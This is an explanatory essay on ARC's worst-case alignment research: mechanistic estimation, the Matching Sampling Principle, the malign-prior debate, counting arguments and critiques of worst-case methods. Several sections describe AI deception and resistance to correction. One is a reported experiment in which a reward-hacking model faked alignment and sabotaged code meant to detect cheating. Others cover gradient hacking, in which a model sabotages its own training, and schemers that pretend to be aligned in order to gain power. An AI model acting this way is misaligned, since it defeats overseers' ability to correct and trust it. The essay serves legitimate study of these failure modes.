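Explanations that appeal to goals cause another problem. We expect a shop to have food because its employees are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and we would struggle to explain the food any other way. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the video equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. ARC would have to allow some appeals to goals and reject others, and Matolcsi never learned how it would decide which.

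ARC had postponed the question of brute facts by studying networks that perform small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where everything can be explained in principle. An ARC researcher later conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid the question, because any model with serious alignment problems will have learned from real data.

### The missing prior over explanations

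In the discussion of Matolcsi's posts, a defender of the plan compared the search to ordinary training. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, yet training sorts them well enough to produce a capable model. A search that paralleled training might therefore treat a fact as brute only if the model does. A deceptive model behaves well for a reason, so the search would then have to find that reason instead of treating the good behaviour as a brute fact.

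A sceptic replied that deep learning can be seen as a preference for simple models combined with updating on data. That preference produces useful models but does not exclude scheming ones. Searching for explanations is harder, because an explanation must reliably cover scheming even when this neither improves its fit to the model's performance nor makes it simpler. It must also leave out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. The sceptic could not see where a "non-malign prior" with these properties would come from.

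This moves the problem of the prior from models to explanations. The objection assumes less than the malign-prior argument of 2016, since it doesn't require an explanation to contain an agent trying to mislead its users. An explanation could be accurate in what it covers but leave out the deception because including it earned no reward.

### Explaining all the computation

In 2026, ARC rejected the assumption that the search has to choose. In 2025, it had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. That was worrying because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is unclear why a model's honesty should need one. ARC now wants to explain everything a purely computational system does. Given a chess program and its opponent, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning,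 more accurately than by playing many games.

The reply separates a network's learned structure from its unstructured detail. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which would cover the structure and help answer typical questions about the network. The detail is endless, so the estimator would calculate more of it when given more time. A question that takes n bits to specify might need n more bits of explanation. Any deceptive strategy the model had learned would be part of the structure, so nobody would have to guess in advance where to look for it.

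ARC would then take as given only facts it learned from the data about the training distribution, preferring simple ones, and explain everything else. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little of a network, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not choose it. ARC concedes that it would still have to allocate capacity when learning these facts, by learning roughly what the model has learned. It also concedes that the new plan is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage.

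The preference for simple facts is a prior, and according to the malign-prior argument, a hypothesis can be simple to state and still make deceptive predictions. If ARC's hypotheses about the data could be like this, a perfect explanation of the network would still start from a false picture of the world. This connection is an inference, though Christiano does say that ARC will have to describe the real world using learned hypotheses, and that how those hypotheses generalise will matter.

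### The Matching Sampling Principle

Since 2025 ARC has measured its progress against random sampling. ARC's *AlgZoo* summarises the Matching Sampling Principle as, roughly, the conjecture that for any computing budget, some mechanistic estimation procedure, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error at least as low as random sampling's.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling estimates that its average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator that had only those results and a rough argument that the average is 0 would correct the argument for just those hundred inputs, giving an estimate of 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs. It could estimate 1 only if it received an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

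Winer illustrates this with the problem of estimating the average of a function λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The value λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Then the values of λ add up to 40.

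- Sampling divides by the numbers checked: 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- The mechanistic estimator divides by all the numbers: 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimator assumes that λ is +1 for about half of the numbers and that its value for one number gives no information about its value for another. Checking a number therefore changes the estimate only by that number's small share. The numbers to check can be chosen at random, as long as the estimator doesn't extrapolate from them to the rest.

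Mathematicians can prove that the two values of λ are equally common in the long run. Winer links the presumption of independence to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how primes are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ over the first N numbers grows hardly faster than √N, which is about what independent coin flips would give. For 2³⁰ coin flips, the average would typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better than 0.04. ARC does not require proof of such presumptions. It expects that if one is wrong, some argument shows why, and that the estimator can take this argument as advice.

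In the formal version, M is the network, θ its weights, π the explanation, x a random input and c a random "context", which works like a question about the network. For every θ there should be a π, not much longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε

average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M

The estimator is allowed about as much time as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, which is 100 runs when ε = 0.1. If M's answers are split evenly between yes and no, the variance is 0.25, so the mean squared error must be at most 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of five percentage points. The random context keeps π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question.

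A simple example suggests why analysis should be able to match sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Detecting the difference from 50% takes about 10,000 samples. But it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that by chance the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time to check only half of them, it can presume that the rest are evenly split.

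Matching sampling in this sense is not enough to estimate rare catastrophes. A combination lock example in *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* helps show why. If one combination in a million opens the lock, guessing that the chance is zero gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹², and sampling needs about a million tries to do as well. An estimator that always answers zero would therefore do at least as well as sampling with fewer tries. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, and its plan for rare catastrophes depends on that advantage.

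### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks made of successive layers, with weights chosen at random. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the inputs and estimates the same statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network on any particular input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that cumulant propagation significantly outperforms sampling for wide networks.

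ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out that a randomly initialised network has no structure that needs explaining, so the estimator needs no advice. A trained network is harder to explain. In a two-layer network, training the second layer can make high-order correlations matter most, and cumulant propagation leaves those out. By November 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it. Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters, would be a huge milestone.

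The table shows where ARC now works with averages and where it still allows for an adversary.

| Part of the problem | ARC's assumption |
|---|---|
| Weights of a random network | Typical of random weights, so good average accuracy is enough |
| Questions about a network | Random, so the estimator can be wrong on a few |
| Weights of a trained network | Possibly optimised to fool people, so they need a mechanistic explanation |
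| The world that produces the data | Not trying to fool anyone, apart from deliberate data poisoning, so sampling is acceptable |

ARC hopes to turn the trained case into something like the random one. Weights that look very unusual among random weights might be typical of some other distribution, and the explanation would describe that distribution. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is an extreme example. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also need longer programs that run faster. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked, because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says that continued failure to find good toy examples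 would be a huge red flag.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

A trained network might be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, analyzing the weights alone would not reveal a plan to misbehave later.

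ARC proposes building the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. Under the "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor more time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the whole process would take twice as long, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

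Suppose a model learns that some chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and no human knows this. The explanation would come to include the same fact during training, so the estimated chance of catastrophe would rise if the model planned to sell refrigerators containing the chemical. In the ELK report, the human simulator fails because people lack information the model has learned. Here the overseer would learn that information alongside the model, without having to put it into human terms.

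Watching training also reveals selection that isn't visible in the weights. Suppose a training algorithm generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network may have scored highest by luck, without any special structure. Someone who watched the process would know this, but could not give a short proof of it to someone who saw only the weights. ARC therefore allows an explanation to assert such facts without proof, and relies on the explaining algorithm being accurate on average over the randomness in training. Because the estimator does not have to catch false explanations, the process that writes explanations has to be trustworthy.

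The plan also faces a practical obstacle, because companies often build new models by further training old ones, and nobody recorded an explanation while the old ones were being trained. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask a company to train a model from scratch, and that this could make the plan fail.

### What has changed in the worst-case standard

Christiano still tests algorithms against hostile models. He asks whether a method would produce good behaviour even if the model's only aim were a low loss, and whether it would detect a schemer that wanted a low loss as a step towards taking over. Training on an objective based on mechanisms might distinguish such a model from an honest one, which is impossible with an objective based only on behaviour. ARC still requires methods to be competitive, and Christiano is prepared to abandon any that does not scale as well as training.

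But the plan now depends on an assumption that ARC acknowledges is uncertain: explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds far more complex behaviour, can also find the explanations, though he thinks the chance is below 50%. Under the 2021 rules, a breaker could describe a network that is easy to train but far too hard to explain, and the builder would have to rule it out. ARC instead treats the assumption as a conjecture that it can test on one type of network after another. The finished method must still meet the worst-case standard, but ARC no longer applies that standard to the question of whether such a method is possible.

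ARC has also limited what it promises. Matolcsi asked what happens if the AI guarding the vault designs another AI to do the job. ARC replied in 2026 that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, just as it might fail at any other difficult task. ARC aims to show how to align systems built in the current paradigm, and it would offer the same techniques to AIs doing research as to human researchers.

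## Whether the malign prior is a realistic adversary

ARC still tests its methods against models that behave well only as a step towards taking over. The agents in Christiano's 2016 argument are the most extreme models of this kind, and many readers doubt that they could steer anyone's predictions. Christiano has defended the argument in detail against several critics, but in reply to a review of Xu's post, he agreed that a malign universal prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025.

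### Exploiting a prior that nobody can compute

The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in 2024 that the argument had never made sense. The objection starts from the fact that the universal prior is uncomputable. The agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a computable substitute.

Anyone designing a practical substitute for the exact universal prior would want quick answers, so they would choose something like a speed prior. The agents can predict what users of that prior will do, but they can't influence it because it gives their slow program hardly any weight. The exact universal prior does give the program weight, but the agents can't work out what its users will do.

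Suppose the substitute runs for long enough to simulate the agents' universe. If the agents then simulate someone using it, their simulation contains a copy of themselves that runs more slowly than the original. If the copy runs at a tenth of the speed, and the user reads a message that the agents wrote in year one million of their history, the agents won't see this happen until year ten million at the earliest, when it is too late to change the message. nostalgebraist allows that they might guess instead, for example by assuming that a channel someone has used once will be used again. But they would also have to guess which message would serve them best in a distant future they haven't simulated.

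One commenter replied that the agents only need to reason about the prior with less computation than the learner uses to apply it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a second government and hiring nine more experts. The commenter accepted that this requires the learner to be inefficient. If a learner already makes the best possible use of its computing power, no hypothesis inside it can predict better than the alternatives, and the agents have nothing to exploit.

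Charlie Steiner, who tried in 2022 to estimate the relevant bit counts, found a way for the agents to get around the fact that the exact prior is uncomputable. They can simulate a universe that is computable except for an oracle that returns the universal prior's predictions. They run it until someone is about to consult the oracle, copy the data that person has collected, and add the continuation they want. To follow the person beyond that point, they simulate what happens after each possible answer. This requires one extra bit for every bit of the oracle's output, but other programs can't compute the output either and need the same extra bits.

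Christiano saw a different difficulty: sometimes the best way to predict data is to simulate the exact history that produced it, which can take a great deal of computation. He granted that this might make the universal prior benign once it has been updated on real data, though agents in very large universes might have enough computation to run the simulations.

So the computational objection is not decisive against the idealised prior, but it is much stronger against any method that someone could run. Another commenter preferred to call the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. Whether the agents succeed depends on how somebody got access to an uncomputable prior, which the usual versions of the story don't explain.

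### Finding a channel, and paying for it

In 2021 Cohen, whose imitation algorithm asks for help when its leading models disagree, disputed the claim that agents can easily find their output channel. In Cohen's argument, the program is a machine with work tapes, on which it simulates the agents' universe, and an output tape that it can write to but never read. Nothing on the work tapes gives evidence about what is on the output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0 in the same situation. Agents who want the next bit to be 1 therefore seem to have no reason to prefer one action to another.

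Christiano answered that the agents would send the whole camera record, followed by the false prediction. Suppose the record so far is 0110 and the agents want the next predicted bit to be 1. They send a beam of photons that encodes 01101, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A machine that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints 10010, which contradicts the record from the first bit, so updating discards that machine. Any machine that prints the record correctly from the beam also prints the final 1.

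The agents can send the same sequence through many channels at once. They win if the machines that read any of these channels have more combined weight than the machines that read the camera. In Christiano's illustrative figures, the camera gets a share of 2^(−1000) and the highest-energy events in the universe get 2^(−600). In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, the camera's data might sit on a hard drive, spread across a huge number of cells in a pattern that only the drive's design makes meaningful. Agents could put the same data into a single cell, one bit per time step. The camera appears earlier in history and has fewer interesting things around it, but Christiano thought these advantages were small.

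Cohen also questioned whether the agents would want to lie. If they think someone is running their universe to predict data, they may expect the run to end as soon as a prediction fails. Lying would then be suicide, and most of their civilisation would oppose it. Christiano replied that the agents have no stake in any one machine, because the same agents exist in infinitely many machines. In his view, they care about the total weight of the machines that print what they want.

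A program without agents might also make the anthropic update. It would pick out data that feed into important decisions and then predict them without manipulation. Cohen estimated how many bits each approach would need.

| What the program must specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess a working channel | 40 | 18–150 |
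| The agents decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| The agents decide to lie later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **All of the above** | **96** | |
| The same selection without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

Each range is Cohen's 50% interval for where the guess would end up after another hour of thought. On the best guesses, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, so the odds favour it by about 7 × 10¹⁹ to one.

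Christiano thought the comparison was unfair to the agents. The honest program has to search many possible worlds for important predictions. A similar program could search those worlds for signals that a civilisation has planted on purpose, which should be easier to specify because the civilisation wants them to be. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and tentatively estimated that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

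The two decisions in the table still add 20 bits, which is equivalent to assuming that one civilisation in a million attempts the scheme. Christiano called this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". By the end, the two sides were arguing over a few dozen bits that neither could measure.

Another critic suggested that rival groups of agents with opposing aims would leave each other so little influence that few would bother trying to manipulate the prior. Christiano replies that while few groups try, the prior is nearly benign and a newcomer can gain a great deal. More groups should join until the gains are small, but by then manipulators would hold most of the prior's weight, so enough competition to deter newcomers would mean the prior is already malign.

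### Is it an error to believe in the simulators?

The debate so far assumes that a learner makes a mistake when it gives weight to the agents. Kosoy, who sketched the voting algorithm with a known limit on malign weight, argued in a review of Xu's post that the danger has little to do with Solomonoff's measure of simplicity. She thinks it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, can work out what sorts of civilisation arise in simple universes, and is "cartesian". A cartesian learner's hypotheses are about its own observations, so each has to explain where in the world the learner is.

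Her example is a being that wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards tell it that they have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands the laws of their world, but these don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Being in a simulation would explain this, since simulators would choose to simulate whoever makes the important decisions. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to please whoever runs it.

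A critic asked why an AI would be misled by the malign prior if Kosoy, on reflection, would not be. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. A milkmaid has less reason to think she is simulated, because nobody would bother to deceive her. An AI and its users could therefore reason equally well and end up with different beliefs.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the thought experiment, humanity must either fight an alien civilisation or give in to its unjust demands, and asks an honest superintelligent oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the answer is to fight. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such moments are easy to run, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one.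 It guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' and that the simulators will show it an approving president only if humanity gives in. It therefore honestly predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that, if the farmer existed, living such a detailed life would give the farmer good evidence of not being in a simulation.

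Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The oracle is then almost certainly in a simulation, but the real decision matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones combined. A decision-maker who weights each possibility by its stakes would therefore act as if the situation were real.

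This remedy works only if the system already knows what it values. One commenter pointed out that an AI that learns human values by observing people could be shown simulated people with different values. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a reader proposed that an agent could refuse to cooperate with anyone who tries to invade its prior. Another reader answered that malign hypotheses don't look like intruders to the agent. Its model of the world starts predicting that most of its available actions will end in disaster, and the agent has no other model to check this prediction against.

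Cole Wyeth, who wrote that 2025 post, used to think there was no attack, because if a sound method of inference gives weight to simulators then so should we. Wyeth now thinks the universal prior makes a real mistake, since it treats being inside a predictor as improbable and we do not. Wyeth compares this to arguing that being a thinking being instead of a rock is so unlikely that a thinking being must have arranged it. People can reject that argument, but Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than they do.

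Wyeth still lists many conditions the agents' universe would have to meet. Life must evolve there fairly early, because late moments take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't easily predict. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

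The choice of remedy depends on whether the learner is making a mistake. If it is, a better prior would remove the problem, as Christiano's "plan A" assumes, but if the inference is sound, a learner with a better prior would reach the same conclusion. Kosoy asked Christiano to suppose that a physical constant had exactly the value that simulators would favour, and that nothing else explained it. Believing in simulators would then be ordinary science. Kosoy has proposed a theory of induction in which hypotheses do not have to specify where the learner is. Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the agents' advantages, but doubted that it would reduce their lead below about 30 bits, the most he thought cautious voting schemes could handle.

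### Decisions without feedback

Steiner had expected to show that the universal prior isn't malign, but the estimates suggested that it is. Someone who takes in ten million bits per second for 80 years receives about 10¹⁶ bits. A program that simulates the whole universe to predict those bits might need a few hundred bits for the laws of physics and a few thousand for the design of a simple observer. Most of the program's length goes to picking out one observer from all the similar ones.

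If only one person in a universe ever consults an oracle for the universal prior, the agents can pick that person out by this fact alone, and their hypothesis outweighs the ordinary physical one. The physical hypothesis gets more weight if everybody consults an oracle, because doing so no longer singles anyone out. An oracle would be least trustworthy for the first person to use it for a crucial decision.

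Steiner nevertheless concluded that this is no big deal, because nobody has such an oracle. Another reviewer of Xu's post doubted the danger for a different reason. The universal prior's total error is limited, so agents who keep using their influence must eventually lose it. This guarantee fails only where the world reacts to the predictions, and the reviewer expected a good theory of such cases to solve the problem of malign agents too.

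Christiano replied that the agents need only important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, and the ability to recognise them. They can then predict correctly everywhere else. The reviewer accepted the emphasis on feedback but saw it as a matter of training data, which developers could supply in advance if they knew the right answers. Christiano answered that developers would also need to know which inputs to include. Otherwise, many systems might encounter a dangerous input for the first time at the same moment, with no chance to learn from the result.

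In the same exchange, Christiano explained why he didn't expect the universal prior's malignity to matter in realistic cases. The problem arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, which he called "a pretty messed up situation". He argued that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its computing power. Kosoy objected that the learner would only have to reason about the agents, not run them. Christiano thought that was wasteful too, because the learner could apply the agents' lessons directly instead of working out what they would conclude. On this view, competitive systems should avoid the problem anyway, though he didn't prove this.

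### From the universal prior to trained networks

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the alien agents. Gradient descent on a network of fixed size can't select a computation that is too large for the network to perform. Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* extends the problem to convolutional networks, but only to those large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. A small network can compute one step of that game, but agents would need an enormous grid and an immense number of steps.

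A network might reason about such agents in the abstract, as people do. Steiner thought this would rarely be useful, because it is very hard to know which bit an alien civilisation wants without simulating the civilisation. A possible exception Steiner gave is a situation where a bomb destroys our universe if the next bit is a 1, since most agents would presumably choose 0.

Agents could still appear in networks, because pursuing goals is a good way to solve problems. In the universal prior, by contrast, they appear because a long enough simulation of a rich universe produces life. Steiner therefore considered evidence about one case only weak evidence about the other.

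Christiano favours studying simple models because he doubts that a scheme that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. This argument applies less well to the universal prior, because Solomonoff induction is simple only to describe, and the aliens depend on its unlimited computing power. nostalgebraist made the related point that idealisations are useful only if they are accurate in the respects that matter for the question. The Bayes-net example in the ELK report is a safer basis for Christiano's inference, because a real network could plausibly do some reasoning of that kind.

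Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a common reason for expecting hostile agents in neural networks. Proponents of the counting argument worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while planning to gain power. They argue that schemers could have a huge variety of goals, whereas a model that isn't scheming must have benign ones. There seem to be more possible schemers, they conclude, so training seems more likely to produce one.

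Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn. Seven switches have 128 settings, so there are 2^128 functions that give a yes or no answer for each setting. If a network has seen the right answers for 64 settings, 2^64 functions still fit, and on average they get half of the other answers right. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to do no better than guessing on the other settings.

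Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that networks with random weights are far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. This bias is strong enough to offset the much greater number of complicated functions. When they changed the initial weights to weaken the bias, trained networks still fitted their training examples but did worse on new cases if the true function was simple.

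*counting arguments in ai safety* says that counting arguments hold only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The dispute is about whether training provides such a reason. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments to creationist ones, which count the possible sequences of a protein, note that very few work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does. Neither evolution nor training works by drawing sequences or networks at random.

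One reply is that networks generalise today because researchers spent years looking for methods that make them do so. Before that work, it was reasonable to expect overfitting, and nobody has yet solved scheming in the same way. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay targets, welcomed the criticism but pointed to other arguments that depend on the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire a slightly wrong goal and later realise that pretending to be aligned would protect that goal. Another commenter agreed that a strict count is very weak evidence, and thought that looser versions, based only on there being many kinds of schemer, were also weak.

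The malign-prior argument differs from a counting argument because it gives almost no weight to the vast majority of programs and depends on which of the shortest ones fit the data. A bias toward simple functions therefore undermines the counting argument but supports one of Christiano's premises. The bias doesn't show that hostile agents are simple by a network's own measure, and the functions in these experiments are much too small to contain such an agent.

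### Bad generalisation and hidden agents

Some failures require no agent with hidden plans. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin after training, the system often ran past it to the end. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels made this much less common. Developers can't supply examples that distinguish the intended goal from another when they don't know the right answers themselves.

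Large language models can generalize far beyond the behavior they were rewarded for. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

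The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Almost the same behaviour earned the reward in both runs, so the difference came from how the model interpreted its cheating. This is good evidence that a network's prior determines which lesson it learns. The most likely source of that prior is the human writing the model was trained on, in which people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways.

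The model in this experiment tried to deceive its overseers, so strategic deception can occur in practice. But the result does not show that the prior favours agents that predict well until lying benefits them. To test that claim, researchers would need an honest model and a deceptive one that fit the training data equally well, and would have to show that training selects the deceptive one because it is simpler. They would also have to rule out that the model had copied the deception from its training text or been rewarded for something similar. In the cheating experiment, the reward favoured dishonest solutions from the start.

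A breaker in ARC's game needs much less than a malign prior to defeat a scheme. The human simulator has no hidden plans, but it is enough if nobody can explain why training would avoid it. The coin experiment makes that kind of failure easy to believe. Under the worst-case standard, the possibility of bad generalisation is therefore enough to reject most of the schemes ARC has considered.

Hidden agents matter when a builder proposes to catch bad generalisation by testing. A husky detector that relies on snow will fail on some photos taken on grass, so a large and varied test should expose it, but an agent that recognises tests could pass all of them. A builder who relies on testing must therefore argue that training won't produce such an agent. The limits on a network's computation are only part of that argument, because they exclude agents that evolve in a simulated universe but not an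 agent that the network's weights encode directly.

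## Whether worst-case research misdirects effort

Even if the sceptics are right that no trained network will ever contain an agent that predicts well only until lying would benefit it, designing against such agents could still be worthwhile. A defence against them might also prevent more ordinary failures. For example, a training penalty that reliably favoured honest reporters over human simulators would be useful in networks with no hidden plan. But the people looking for that penalty have less time to develop methods that only need to work in typical cases. Some critics think this is a poor use of their time. Others, who are more worried about AI, think the research isn't pessimistic enough.

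### A standard that may be impossible to meet

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano names feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about his approach. He based his estimate of the odds of success partly on how often theoretical computer scientists either solve a problem or work out why they can't. But researchers often choose problems that look solvable. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that people work on alignment because it is important instead, and that nobody has made sure a solution exists. The success rate in computer science therefore probably makes success in alignment look more likely than it is.

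People aren't perfectly robust either. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope points out that enough pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly. We don't conclude that everyone is unaligned, because people try to stay out of such situations. Pope thinks an AI that avoids corrupting inputs would be far easier to build than one immune to all of them.

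This answers a demand for perfect robustness better than it answers Christiano's narrower demand, which concerns only systems that deceive their developers and resist correction. A deceptive system would not try to avoid situations where it could safely betray people.

Christiano hopes that if the search for a worst-case solution fails, it will still produce a hard case that shows what causes misalignment. He thinks worst-case alignment would be worth studying even if it were as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers haven't settled that question, but they have learned something about why it is so hard. The human simulator is probably the best hard case ARC has found, since it gives anyone with a new scheme a specific failure to rule out. How useful it is in practice depends on whether real networks ever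 learn anything like it.

### Exotic failures and ordinary remedies

Worst-case research would be very inefficient if every exotic problem needed its own solution. In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* (2021), Christiano explains why he doesn't expect this. He wants simple algorithms that people could use today, and he often finds exotic problems useful as extreme cases that illustrate a principle. He assumes that developers can train a system to answer questions using everything the model has learned, and that this system keeps up as the model improves. Any model capable enough to cause an exotic failure would then also give developers the knowledge to prevent it.

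One example is gradient hacking, in which a model sabotages its own training. Suppose training would normally move a model's weights to setting A and then to setting B, where the model would behave much better. To avoid B, the model could make sure it behaves badly at A. Developers usually calculate the loss from behaviour alone, so A would have a high loss and training would move the weights back before they reached B.

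To do this, the model has to understand its own weights and predict how training will change them. The question-answerer would understand the same things. If developers asked it what the loss at A should be, it could recommend a low one, because A leads to B. Christiano only meant to correct the loss so that the sabotage fails, though one reader took this as a plan to penalise models for attempting it.

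In the other example, people have no microscopes, but an AI understands the microscopic world. Events there affect people in ways that look like chance, such as who gets ill. The AI could gain power in that world for generations before anyone noticed. To judge its plans, people would need to know what happens after their descendants discover microbes, and nobody can train a model on outcomes that far away. But an AI that makes such plans can already predict events generations ahead, so a question-answerer that generalises equally well could tell people where the plans lead.

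If Christiano is right, one solution would handle many failure stories, and studying exotic failures misdirects much less effort than it seems to. But the whole argument depends on the question-answerer, and building one is close to the problem that ARC posed later that year as ELK. Nobody has found a way to build one that works in the worst case. Christiano strongly suspected that the final algorithm would look quite different. Although he doesn't make the connection, the same reasoning would apply to malign hypotheses, because agents that know when they are going to lie have the knowledge that a question-answerer would need to expose them.

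### Stories that nobody can check

Computer security researchers can learn by breaking things, since it is usually clear whether a break-in worked. Pope argues that alignment researchers mostly lack such clear signals, and gives the example of "optimization demons". These are self-reinforcing patterns that, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested, might exploit flaws in a search process and take it over. Another writer then built a case in which gradient descent produced such a pattern, but with only 16 dimensions and in very unnatural conditions. About two and a half years later, someone raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results. This was weak evidence that the problem shrinks as networks grow, but people still disagreed about what either result meant.

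Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables and analogies, instead of evidence. They aren't criticizing ARC, whose failure stories are much more specific. A builder can defeat such a story by finding a contradiction in it, which is real feedback. Researchers can use it to learn whether a scheme fails in the world the story describes, but not whether that world resembles ours.

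In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt where failure would be catastrophic, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims.

He gave examples later in 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the organisation Conjecture. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way nobody intended, in advance. If deceptive models turn out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance of studying them in advance too. And if a method requires understanding a model's internals, researchers can try it on models that aren't yet dangerous. Such experiments can show early failures, but they can't show that a method will keep working on a model far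 more capable than any researchers have tested.

The complaint about feedback applied best to the ELK contest, in which ARC both supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries. It applies less well to ARC's current work, where anyone can measure whether an estimator matches sampling on a given network. In 2026, Christiano described ARC's plans as less ambiguous and easier to falsify than a year earlier. He thinks that if the plans are going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He had set himself an earlier deadline of the end of 2022, and the programme continued past it by changing direction.

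### Whether training is an opponent

A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argues that alignment research doesn't face this problem. A technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, since gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Shlegeris and Christiano had made similar points in 2021.

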